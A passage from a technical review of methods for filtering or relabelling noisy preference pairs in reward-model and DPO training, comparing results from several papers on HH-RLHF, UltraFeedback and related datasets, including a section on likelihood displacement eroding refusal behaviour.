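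The model trained on the original labels peaked at around 4,500 steps, then declined on all three validation sets, while the models trained on flipped or soft labels remained stable. With about 153,000 training pairs and 32 pairs per step, one pass through the data takes about 4,800 steps. Most of the decline therefore comes during the second pass, when the model is trained on the same labels again and can start to memorize them. The decline isn't a reason to flip or remove pairs if a developer stops after one pass.

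### Effects on the trained language model

How well a reward model guides later training matters more than how it ranks existing responses. Wang and colleagues used each reward model to train a language model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They removed the KL penalty to make differences between the reward models easier to see. When the reward model had been trained on the original labels, the language model's distance from its starting point rose rapidly late in training and fluctuated, whereas it increased steadily with flipped or soft labels. Most developers keep the KL penalty, which would probably hide some of this difference.

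GPT-4 then compared the responses with those of a language model trained with the standard reward model, on 100 prompts per task. The results below are for flipping the labels of the lowest-margin pairs.

| Task | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 66 | 24 | 10 |
| Helpfulness | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Summaries of posts like those in training | 53 | 5 | 42 |
| Summaries of other texts | 53 | 12 | 35 |

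Flipping the disputed labels made a large difference for harmlessness and none for helpfulness. With 100 prompts, 53 wins and 42 losses could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that labels for harmful prompts are noisier, or that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict during training. If they conflict, some of the disputed labels may come from raters who preferred a more forthcoming answer to a risky question. Flipping those labels would make the model more cautious even if the raters had made no mistake.

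For summaries of posts like those in training, flipping labels worked less well than leaving them unchanged and training the reward model to give a larger score difference to pairs with larger mean margins. The method without flipping won 65 comparisons and lost 25. Wang and colleagues think this is because the summary data contain fewer errors for flipping to correct. So the benefit of correcting disputed labels seems to depend heavily on the dataset, and results from HH-RLHF may not carry over to cleaner ones.

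GPT-4 judged these comparisons and also produced the cleaned validation labels. In a check on model outputs, it agreed with people 91% of the time, while people agreed with each other 93% of the time. This suggests that GPT-4 is reliable when the difference in quality is obvious, but it could still share a bias with the corrected reward models on close comparisons.

### Removing small margins of either sign

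Lin and colleagues delete pairs instead of changing their labels. They keep the 40% to 90% of pairs with the largest absolute margins and train a new reward model on them. This removes near-ties and keeps the confidently disputed pairs that Wang and colleagues would flip, so the pair about studying for a test would stay in the training data.

Their argument for the filter compares the usual loss with one that weights the two responses by how often raters would choose them. If $m$ is a pair's margin and $p = \sigma(m)$ the chance that a rater prefers the chosen response, they give the mean squared difference between the two losses as

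$$\text{MSE} = \Big[\text{Var}(p) + \big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^2\Big] \times \mathbb{E}[m^2]$$

The term in square brackets is small when $p$ is high and similar across pairs, so they recommend pairs with large and consistent margins. But multiplying the two averages is valid only if $p$ and $m$ are unrelated, and $p$ is calculated from $m$. For a single pair, the squared difference is $(1-p)^2 m^2$. This is zero for an exact tie, rises to 0.078 at a margin of about 1.3, and falls to 0.020 at a margin of 3. A near-tie causes almost no error because its loss is about 0.69 whichever response the label favors. Reducing this error would mean removing pairs with moderate margins, so the argument doesn't justify removing near-ties.

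The experiments are better evidence than the proof. Lin and colleagues filtered HH-RLHF for three base models, trained each model with reinforcement learning, and asked GPT-4 to compare the model's answers with the chosen responses in the test set. They also ran a DPO version that filtered by implicit margin. The table shows the win rates and, in brackets, the share of pairs kept.

| Model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
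|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
| Llama 2 7B with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

The filtered subsets did best in all four cases. Their advantage is probably smaller than the table suggests, because Lin and colleagues tried several subset sizes and report only the best, whereas the full dataset has only one size. For Mistral, even discarding 40% of the pairs at random raised the win rate by 4.5 points. The best random subset is a fairer baseline, and the filtered subsets still beat it by 6 to 11 points. With 512 test prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all four results.

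The reason the filter helped is less clear. Filtering left the reward models' test accuracy about the same, so they were no better at ranking ordinary pairs of responses. They may have been better at ranking the new responses the language model produced during training, which the test set doesn't cover. Their higher confidence could also be the reason, because it acts like a weaker KL penalty. Comparing the language models at the same distance from their starting point would help separate these explanations.

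Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 of the training pairs 12 times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest margins, all 12 judgments agreed for more than half of the pairs, and GPT-4 matched 83% of the original labels. Among the fifth with the smallest margins, all 12 agreed for fewer than 40% of the pairs, and GPT-4 matched fewer than half of the labels. Each fifth has only about 100 pairs, so a result slightly below 50% is consistent with chance agreement.

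In another test, a reward model trained only on the pairs with the smallest margins had an accuracy below 50%. If those pairs were simply near-ties, accuracy should have been about 50%. A likely reason it was lower is that the reward model used for filtering had trained on the same labels, so the small-margin group contains more than its share of labels that conflict with the rest of the data.

Performance also declined when the filter became too strict. Lin and colleagues got the best results when they kept 50% to 60% of HH-RLHF, and they suspect that a smaller, more uniform set teaches the reward model an oversimplified preference. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports a similar limit for training a language model directly on preference pairs. When the researchers discarded the closest 20% or 40% of pairs, it made little difference whether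 they measured closeness by the overall score or by the largest difference on a single requirement. When they discarded the closest 90%, scores on two tests of instruction following fell sharply. They take this as a sign that some harder pairs are useful, but a tenth of the data might have been too little even if chosen at random.

### Pairs with high or unstable loss

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025; not the group behind *Diverging Preferences*) sort pairs by their loss over several passes through the training data. Most pairs are "robust", with a low average loss. Non-robust pairs have a high loss, and the model usually ranks them against their label. Ambiguous pairs have a loss that varies a lot from pass to pass, and the model's predictions for them are close to random. The researchers read some of the ambiguous pairs and found a number in which people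 would struggle to tell the two responses apart.

To test the effect of each kind, the team trained reward models on subsets half the size of the full HH-RLHF dataset, then used those reward models to train language models. They used GPT-4 to compare the language models' responses with reference responses.

| Reward model's training data | Helpfulness: wins / losses | Harmlessness: wins / losses |
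|---|---|---|
| Robust half | 40.7% / 21.6% | 64.3% / 17.7% |
| All pairs | 32.0% / 25.0% | 40.3% / 20.7% |
| Non-robust half | 20.3% / 30.0% | 34.0% / 20.0% |
| Ambiguous half | 25.3% / 47.4% | 23.3% / 18.0% |

The robust half beat the full dataset on both tasks. Unlike the experiment with separate tenths, this tests removal directly, because it compares the full dataset with what remains after half is removed. The two worse halves are harder to compare. Three halves of one dataset must overlap, and since most pairs are robust, the non-robust and ambiguous halves probably contain many pairs with fairly low losses. The helpfulness results therefore don't show that ambiguous pairs do more damage than mislabelled ones.

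High loss also can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the model is slow to learn. Zhang and colleagues treat non-robust and ambiguous pairs together as noise, but they warn against letting a reward model choose its own training data. For example, a model that wrongly scores confident answers higher will have a high loss on the pairs that could correct this error. The filter will then remove those pairs, and further training will reinforce the error.

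One method trains two reward models at once. In each batch, each model picks the pairs with the lowest loss for the other to train on, discarding 20% of the batch in the standard setting. The method also sorts the whole dataset from large margins to small ones before each pass. The researchers trained several versions on HH-RLHF and tested them on RewardBench, a public collection of comparisons with known answers. In a second run, they first reversed 40% of the training labels at random.

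| Training method | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, 40% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.5% | 64.4% |
| Large margins first, no filter | 73.7% | 71.5% |
| One model filters its own data | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Two models filter for each other, no sorting | 75.1% | 72.3% |
| Two models filter for each other, large margins first | 77.6% | 74.4% |

On the original labels, the complete method improved accuracy by 11.1 points. Sorting alone, which removes no pairs, accounts for 7.2 of these points. Letting one model filter its own data did worse than sorting alone, which supports the warning about self-selection. Most of the filters described so far rely on a model trained on the same labels, so they run some of the same risk, although they filter once instead of in every batch.

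RewardBench has the same weakness as the filtered validation sets, because comparisons with known answers are a poor test of judgment on matters of taste. But the complete method also raised accuracy on HH-RLHF's own test set from 68.1% to 72.4%. If those test labels are as noisy as the training labels, this is better evidence than a gain on cleaned data, and it conflicts with the small loss that Wang and colleagues found on the original labels. The sorting may explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues' method has no similar step. On UltraFeedback's test set, accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 73.6%.

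The team also checked how well high loss identifies the labels they had reversed. They reversed 40% of the labels, then looked at the 40% of pairs with the highest loss. Of these pairs, 78% had reversed labels with a standard reward model and 83% with the two-model method. Even with the two-model method, deleting the whole group would also remove about 11% of the pairs whose labels had not been reversed. Random reversals are probably easier to find than real mistakes, which tend to occur in close pairs, where a wrong label doesn't raise the loss much.

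### A filter that removes the easy pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) filters in the opposite direction. It adds pairs made by altering existing responses, and keeps a new pair only if a baseline reward model gives its label a probability below 80%, which corresponds to a margin below about 1.4. The filter therefore keeps near-ties and pairs that the baseline ranks against their label, and removes those that the baseline already gets right with confidence. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* also favors small margins, but on ordinary preference data.

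The new pairs include deliberate ties, in which the alteration shouldn't affect quality. The filter keeps a tie only if the baseline gives one of the responses a probability above 70% of being preferred, and a separate term in the loss trains the reward model on the ties that remain. If a rater had to choose between two such responses, the label would look like a preference, so the developers record a tie instead.

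Keeping disputed pairs is less risky here than in HH-RLHF because the developers know what they changed in each response. When the baseline's prediction differs from such a label, the prediction is more likely to be wrong than when it differs from a single crowd worker's vote. The alteration can still fail, for instance by making a response worse in an unintended way, so the recipe includes further checks, such as automatic fluency scoring.

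## Why does DPO often do better without the hardest pairs?

DPO trains the language model directly, so a preference pair can harm the model in ways unrelated to ranking responses. Several teams have found that DPO works better when they leave out pairs with a high loss or a small margin, but they disagree about why. The labels may be wrong, the pairs may be too difficult for the model, or DPO may handle similar responses badly. The apparent improvement may also come only from the filter leading the model to write longer answers, which judge models tend to rate higher.

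### Selective DPO

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that a pair can be too difficult for a model even when its label is right. They first checked whether a pair's difficulty is stable across models and training data. For 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback, they recorded the training step after which a model's implicit margin stayed above a fixed threshold. They repeated this for four models with ten training subsets each, and the models learned the pairs in much the same order across the 40 runs.

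Measuring this for a whole dataset would require testing the model after every update, so the team used held-out DPO loss instead. The two measures had a correlation of about 0.93 in each of the four models. The team split the dataset into random halves three times and trained a model on each half, which gave six models and three held-out losses per pair. Their method, Selective DPO, averages these losses, discards the half of UltraFeedback with the highest averages, and trains on the rest from easiest to hardest.

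The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's. Its length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as GPT-4-Turbo's. On Mistral-7B, this rate was 15.1% for plain DPO and 27.1% for Selective DPO; on Llama-3-8B, it was 18.2% and 24.9%. Selective DPO also scored 7 to 8 points higher on Arena-Hard, which also uses a judge model.

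These comparisons somewhat favor Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues tried five learning rates for their own method but took plain DPO's scores from the paper on SimPO, a variant of DPO. They also decided to keep 50% of the data after looking at win rates on the same 805 prompts.

Another experiment was fairer to plain DPO because it tuned the learning rate for DPO on all the data, then used the same rate for the filtered data. Filtering still helped on all four models and both datasets. Easy pairs worked about as well in random order as in sorted order, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs. But the judge was a reward model, and the win rates were not corrected for length.

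Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favor longer responses. On Mistral-7B, the raw win rate rose by 16.4 points and the length-controlled win rate by 12.0, so length appears to explain some of the gain but not most of it.

### A rerun with another judge

Pang and colleagues reran Selective DPO while testing their own method, which keeps the close pairs. They used the held-out losses that Gao and colleagues released. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates from both papers. The training data is UltraFeedback unless noted.

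| Model and paper | Length-controlled: plain DPO | Length-controlled: Selective DPO | Raw: plain DPO | Raw: Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Gao and colleagues | 18.2% | 24.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, Pang and colleagues | 9.37% | 8.85% | 16.77% | 30.43% |
| Mistral-7B, Gao and colleagues | 15.1% | 27.1% | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-7B, Pang and colleagues | 5.14% | 3.91% | 4.72% | 5.47% |
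| Qwen-2.5-7B, Pang and colleagues | 2.38% | 3.12% | 3.60% | 5.59% |
| Llama-3-8B on Argilla's 7,000 pairs, Pang and colleagues | 2.90% | 3.59% | 12.17% | 5.22% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a modified UltraFeedback, Pang and colleagues | 19.53% | 3.25% | 20.25% | 1.12% |

Both papers probably used the same plain DPO model for Llama-3-8B. Gao and colleagues copied its scores from the SimPO paper, and Pang and colleagues downloaded the models that the SimPO team had released. The raw win rate is similar in both papers, but the length-controlled rate is half as high in Pang and colleagues' paper. This is probably because they used GPT-4.1 as the judge to save money, while the earlier scores came from GPT-4-Turbo. Length-controlled win rates are therefore comparable only within each paper.

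In the rerun on Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO's gain in raw win rate was 13.7 points, compared with 9.8 in the original, but the length-controlled gain disappeared. GPT-4.1 preferred Selective DPO's answers much more often, but the length correction attributes that preference to their length. That correction may be too strong if the longer answers were more useful. On Arena-Hard, plain DPO and Selective DPO scored almost the same (20.4% and 20.5%), which makes a large improvement in quality less likely.

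The rerun doesn't show that filtering hurt Llama-3-8B's performance, because a half-point difference is well within sampling error. The Mistral results are harder to interpret because Pang and colleagues give Selective DPO's raw win rate as 5.47% in one table and 3.73% in another, and plain DPO's rate falls between the two.

The 1% win rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's own instruction-tuned version, looks like the result of a failed training run. Deng and colleagues, who used a different judge, reported a win rate of about 23% for the model before any DPO and a raw win rate of 32% after training it on 6,000 random pairs from a similar dataset. Even an arbitrary selection of pairs shouldn't lower the rate to 1%, so a poor learning rate or another training problem is a more likely cause than the choice of pairs.

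Tuning may also explain some of the other differences. Gao and colleagues tried five learning rates for Selective DPO on Mistral and used $10^{-6}$. Pang and colleagues found that their own method worked best on the same model at $2 \times 10^{-7}$. A method usually does better when its developers tune it than when others run it for comparison, and this applies to both papers.

### Keeping only the largest margins

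Deng and colleagues discard much more, keeping about 10% of the data. They compute a reward-model margin and an implicit margin for each pair, then convert each margin $m$ into a probability that the label is right:

$$p = \frac{m - L}{U - L}$$

The lower limit $L$ is −2, the upper limit $U$ depends on the data, and margins beyond either limit count as equal to it. Treating the two sources as independent, they combine the probabilities:

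$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

With an upper limit of 6, a pair with two margins of 4 has a combined probability of 0.90. If one margin is −1, the probability drops to 0.30, so a pair needs support from both sources to rank highly.

In one experiment, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs at a time. GPT-4 then compared its outputs with reference responses.

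| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Anthropic's dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Reward-model margins near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative reward-model margins | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Largest reward-model margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Highest combined probability | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
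| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Models trained on pairs with margins near zero did 4 to 10 points worse than models trained on random pairs, while those trained on pairs with the most negative margins did 15 to 57 points worse. Most of the harm in these datasets therefore seems to come from disputed pairs rather than near-ties. A large margin from a single source doesn't always mean that a pair is good for training. On the summaries, models trained on the pairs with the largest implicit margins did much worse than models trained on random pairs.

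The benefit of filtering also depended on the dataset. On Anthropic's dialogues, the full dataset did as well as the best selection. On the summaries, 2,000 random pairs beat the full dataset by almost 10 points, so part of filtering's improvement came from training on less data.

For the larger models, Deng and colleagues selected 6,000 pairs by combined probability and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.

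| Model | Length-controlled: all pairs | Length-controlled: selected 10% | Raw: all pairs | Raw: selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.3% | 19.5% | 15.3% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 28.6% | 30.0% | 26.5% | 30.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.0% | 26.0% | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.7% | 46.2% | 38.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct | 50.0% | 50.2% | 46.8% | 49.7% |

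They describe the gains as 3 to 8 points, which is roughly right if you take the better of the two measures for each model. The length-controlled gains range from 0.2 to 8.0 points. Training on less data doesn't explain the gains on the two Llama models, because they did worse when trained on 6,000 random pairs than on the full dataset.

On Llama-3-8B, selecting pairs by implicit margin alone gave a length-controlled win rate of 19.3%, almost the same as using both margins. This suggests that little of the improvement comes from the reward model adding knowledge that the preference dataset lacks. The selected pairs also worked better than the full dataset for three other training methods, with a gain of more than 12 points for IPO.

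Pang and colleagues instead divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. With smaller gaps, both AlpacaEval 2 win rates were lower, the training loss fell more slowly, and the implicit margins stayed smaller. Poor results from training on small-gap pairs alone don't show that removing them from a mixed dataset would help. The same limitation applies to the reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on one tenth of the data at a time.

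Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) use a much lighter filter in *RMO*. Their method, Reward Margin Optimization, removes a pair if the starting model ranks it against its label and training on the full dataset makes the margin even more negative. It then randomly drops some of the remaining pairs with small margins. On 8,000 of Anthropic's pairs, removing 6% raised the length-controlled win rate by 2 to 4 points for four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. When they varied the threshold on the smallest Llama model, removing about 10% worked best. Removing more gave worse results, which they attribute to losing informative pairs.

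The formula in the paper is probably misprinted, because it would keep pairs with small margins and drop pairs with large ones, the opposite of the paper's description. The margins had a standard deviation of about 140 and the threshold was 14, so the printed formula would have removed far more than 6% of the data.

### Wrong labels or difficult pairs?

Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels caused the harm by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in the Argilla dataset. Mistral-7B still got worse when training reached those pairs. If nearly all the labels had been wrong, reversing them should have helped. But reversing also makes any correct labels wrong, so the test doesn't rule out a large number of errors.

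The hard pairs hurt DPO more in UltraFeedback, which has known labeling errors, than in the relatively clean Argilla dataset. This suggests that wrong labels were part of the problem in UltraFeedback. But when the team used a reward model to find and reverse suspicious labels there, plain DPO improved by less than a point on both models, far less than it did from discarding the hardest half. Another method, which treats every label as having a 40% chance of being wrong, made almost no difference.

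Examples from the Argilla dataset include both labeling errors and difficult tasks. In one of the three hardest pairs, a user asks for punctuation in a short text about a ferry trip. The rejected response only adds the punctuation, while the chosen one also adds a description of the route that the user didn't request. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, the labels look correct but the tasks are demanding. One is to add a fifteen-digit number and an eight-digit number, and another is to translate from Japanese to Filipino.

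The examples also suggest that held-out loss measures both difficulty and how much a pair's label conflicts with the rest of the dataset. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected response speaks in a childish voice, with giggles and bouncing. In one of the hardest, the chosen response has a similar gushing voice and the rejected one is a plain "Yes." A model trained on the other half of the data has probably learned that responses in this voice are usually rejected, so a pair where one is chosen gets a high loss even though the task is easy.

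Results from Deng and colleagues support this interpretation. When they trained a model only on pairs with the most negative margins, its loss fell as quickly as when they used only pairs with the most positive margins. The loss fell slowly only on pairs with margins near zero. Held-out loss is highest when the implicit margin is most negative, so the pairs that Gao and colleagues call hardest may be quite easy to learn without the opposing pairs.

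A falling loss doesn't prove that a model has learned the intended skill, though. In the addition pair, the chosen response gives only the sum, and the rejected one begins with a short introduction. A small model that can't add such numbers could still lower its loss by learning to prefer bare answers, which would change its style without improving its arithmetic.

The best evidence that models' limited ability explains this comes from comparing models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models on increasing shares of the Argilla dataset, starting with the easiest pairs. They ran each size ten times and fitted a curve to the win rates to find the best share.

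| Parameters | Best share of the data |
|---|---|
| 3 billion | 64% |
| 7 billion | 71% |
| 14 billion | 81% |

If the same wrong labels harmed every model equally, the best share shouldn't change this much with size. Larger models may be able to use pairs that are too difficult for smaller ones. They may also be better at identifying errors. A small model could assign a high loss to both wrong labels and difficult but correct ones, while a larger model ranks more of the correct ones as easy. The larger model's best share would then be larger even if difficult pairs were harmless to the small model. To separate these explanations, the team could train both models on pairs ranked by the same large model. They did use a 3-billion-parameter model to rank pairs for a 7-billion-parameter one, and the results were slightly worse than with the larger model's own ranking, which fits both explanations.

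Deng and colleagues' results are also consistent with model size playing a role. Their selection method raised the length-controlled win rate by 6.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by only 0.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. But this is a single comparison, and the larger model's raw win rate still rose by 2.9 points.

Discarding difficult pairs can lower scores on tasks other than chat. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Gao and colleagues' Mistral model scored 30.4% after plain DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of mathematical examples and to answer format, because the model often gave the right number in a conversational style that didn't fit the test's required format. In the rerun by Pang and colleagues, the score fell only from 30.5%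 to 28.5%, so the larger drop may be specific to one training run.

### How DPO can make a good response less likely

Training on a correctly labeled pair can still cause harm through likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the chosen response falls along with that of the rejected one. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) explains how this happens, and the mechanism is easiest to see when each response is a single token.

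A language model represents the prompt as an internal vector $h$. Each token $z$ has its own vector $W_z$, and its score is $h \cdot W_z$. The model turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. DPO tries to widen the gap between the chosen token $c$ and the rejected token $r$, so it moves $h$ in the direction $W_c - W_r$. A step of size $\eta$ changes the score of every token by

$$\eta\, W_z \cdot (W_c - W_r)$$

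This includes tokens that appear in neither response. In an invented example, the model can answer "No", "Never" or "Yes", and the label prefers "No" to "Never". The first number in each answer's vector represents how negative the answer is, and the second represents some other feature. The direction $W_c - W_r$ is (−1, 1), and the step size is 0.5.

| Response | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
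|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 0) | −1 | 60% | 41% |
| Never (rejected) | (3, −1) | −2 | 30% | 8% |
| Yes | (−2, 0) | +1 | 10% | 51% |

"No" was twice as likely as "Never" before training and is now about five times as likely, so the DPO loss has gone down. But the most likely answer is now "Yes". Both responses in the pair are negative, but "Never" is more strongly negative, so training the model to separate them makes negative answers in general less likely.

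Displacement can also be harmless. If the rejected response had been "Yes", a step of 0.1 would lower "No" from 60% to 56% and raise "Never" from 30% to 42%. The chosen response would become less likely, but the probability would move to an answer with nearly the same meaning.

Razin and colleagues trained real models on a single prompt and found that probability can shift from the preferred response to one with the opposite meaning or to one with the same meaning. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" took its place. The preferred response can therefore lose probability even when responses are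 short and no pairs conflict.

For longer responses, the model has an internal vector at every position. Let $a$ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and $b$ the sum over the rejected one. The team derived a similarity score from a simplified model of training, which they call the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = a \cdot b - \lVert a \rVert^2$$

If $a$ is (2, 0), the score is −4 when $b$ is (0, 2) and zero when $b$ is also (2, 0). A longer rejected response can have a larger sum in the same direction, such as $b$ = (4, 0), which gives a score of +4, so the team filters with a length-adjusted version of the score.

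To test the score, they trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different levels of similarity. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the group with the lowest scores. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a comparison of only their last internal vectors predicted displacement. A filter for nearly identical wording may therefore miss the pairs that cause displacement.

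Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, and labeled refusals as better than compliant answers. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. DPO reduced the share of training prompts the model refused from 74.4% to 33.4%. For a smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, the share fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. As in the example with "No" and "Never", training the model to prefer one refusal over another moved probability to responses with the opposite meaning.

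Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores made refusal rates rise instead of fall. Less training can't explain the rise, since it would only have left the model closer to where it started. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Adding a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response also prevented the fall, though refusals increased less than with filtering.

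Wrong labels did not cause the displacement. When both answers are refusals, the choice between them may be arbitrary, but either label favors a refusal, and breaking ties at random gave similar results. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer generally had lower similarity scores and were less likely to cause displacement.

A reward model doesn't have this problem because it only scores responses, and it makes no difference if both scores fall by the same amount. A language model's probabilities for all possible responses must add up to one, so any probability that the pair loses goes to responses that no rater compared. A reward model can still learn the wrong pattern from a close pair, but evidence that DPO does better without such pairs isn't a reason to remove them from reward-model training.

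### Which explanation fits the gains in chat?

Displacement probably isn't the main reason filtering helps on UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests displacement is usually harmless there. Pang and colleagues also filtered UltraFeedback by the similarity score. On Llama-3-8B, plain DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 9.4%, which fell to 8.1% when they removed the most similar 10% of pairs and to 6.2% when they removed half. Three loss functions intended to prevent displacement did even worse, at 4.3% to 4.6%, although better tuning might have helped them.

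Filtering out pairs with small rating gaps may not remove many pairs of similar responses. Pang and colleagues used a separate text-embedding model to measure the distance between the responses in each pair, and found that responses with smaller rating gaps tended to be further apart. They suspect the embedding model caused this result. But two responses can also have equal ratings because they have different strengths, and DPO can learn from such a pair without separating near-copies.

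Pang and colleagues also trained on 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same high rating, and on another 2,000 in which both had the same low rating. The raw win rate of Llama-3-8B fell from 10.2% to 6.3% with the high-rated pairs and to 7.6% with the low-rated pairs, while that of Mistral-7B rose slightly, from 1.2% to 2.4% and 1.9%. None of the labels conflict with the ratings, so the harm to Llama must have another cause, such as arbitrary labels or displacement.

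Wrong or conflicting labels better explain the gains that Deng and colleagues report, because the pairs with the most negative margins did by far the most damage in their experiments. Their results on iterative DPO also make length an unlikely explanation. In iterative DPO, the model writes new responses each round, a reward model picks the best and worst for each prompt, and the model is trained on these pairs with DPO. They ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts each and compared training on all the pairs with training on only 5,000 per round.

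| Model after three rounds | Pairs kept | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | All | 29.0% | 30.9% | 2,736 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25% | 32.3% | 33.9% | 2,565 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | All | 44.5% | 53.1% | 2,860 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25% | 48.5% | 55.0% | 2,774 |

Models trained on the filtered pairs won more often and gave shorter answers. Llama-3-8B did slightly worse with filtering in the first round, and its gain came only in later rounds.

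Length is a much more serious concern for Selective DPO. Like other filters based on a model trained on the same dataset, it can reinforce a bias in the labels. If longer responses win most of the pairs, the pairs that shorter responses win will have a high held-out loss, and the filter will remove them. Gao and colleagues found only weak differences in length between easy and difficult pairs, so length probably isn't the whole reason DPO does better without the difficult ones. They could test this by removing the same number of pairs at each level of length difference, which would stop the filter from changing how often the longer response wins.

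## Why do some experiments find small-gap pairs the most useful?

Xuan Qi, Rongwu Xu and Zhijing Jin recommend nearly the opposite of Selective DPO. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, they rank the pairs in a dataset by implicit margin and keep only the lowest 10%. Models trained on that tenth often matched or beat models trained on the full dataset. Other studies also find uses for small-gap pairs. Much of the conflict with results that favor filtering seems to arise because the studies define a small gap differently and their labels differ in reliability.

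### Training on the lowest tenth

The method needs a language model that has already been through preference training, called the selector, and a copy of that model from before the training. Qi and colleagues used a DPO-trained Llama-3-8B as the selector. They computed each pair's implicit margin from the two models, then trained other models on the selected pairs.

They trained a reward model with 2 billion parameters on each of four datasets and measured its accuracy on RewardBench. One dataset, SHP, has 385,000 human preferences. The other three, Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow, each have 61,000 to 100,000 pairs with automatic labels. The table shows two of RewardBench's four parts, Chat-Hard and Reasoning. In Chat-Hard, the worse answer often looks attractive. Reasoning tests whether the reward model scores correct mathematics and code higher.

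| Dataset | Chat-Hard: all pairs | Chat-Hard: random 10% | Chat-Hard: lowest 10% | Reasoning: all pairs | Reasoning: random 10% | Reasoning: lowest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 60.4% | 51.6% | 63.4% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| Skywork | 68.9% | 64.3% | 77.9% | 83.5% | 63.4% | 61.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 60.3% | 59.8% | 64.3% | 70.6% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| RLHFlow | 71.3% | 69.4% | 71.0% | 77.2% | 75.6% | 69.9% |

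On Skywork, the tenth of pairs with the smallest gaps scored 9 points higher than the full dataset on Chat-Hard but 22 points lower on Reasoning. The subset also scored lower on Reasoning for the other three datasets, and its overall score was lower for three of the four. Qi and colleagues state that their subset beats the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but in their reward-model table it does so in 11 of 20 comparisons. The overall score isn't a plain average of its four parts. A plain average would put the subset ahead on three datasets, so the winner depends on the weight given to Reasoning.

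Training on a random tenth of Skywork lowered the Reasoning score by 20 points, so most of the loss with the smallest-gap tenth came from having less data. On RLHFlow, a random tenth lowered the score by less than 2 points and the smallest-gap tenth by more than 7, so most of that loss came from the selection. The smallest-gap tenth may contain few pairs about mathematics and code, and counting its pairs by topic would test this. Reasoning also requires telling similar answers apart, since some of its wrong programs differ from the correct ones by a single small bug. Training on small-gap pairs therefore didn't improve this ability in general, although it clearly helped with deceptive chat answers.

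For DPO, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Tulu 3 project and tested it on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Dataset | Length-controlled: all pairs | Length-controlled: random 10% | Length-controlled: lowest 10% | Raw: all pairs | Raw: random 10% | Raw: lowest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% | 16.5% | 15.5% | 16.7% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% | 17.5% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
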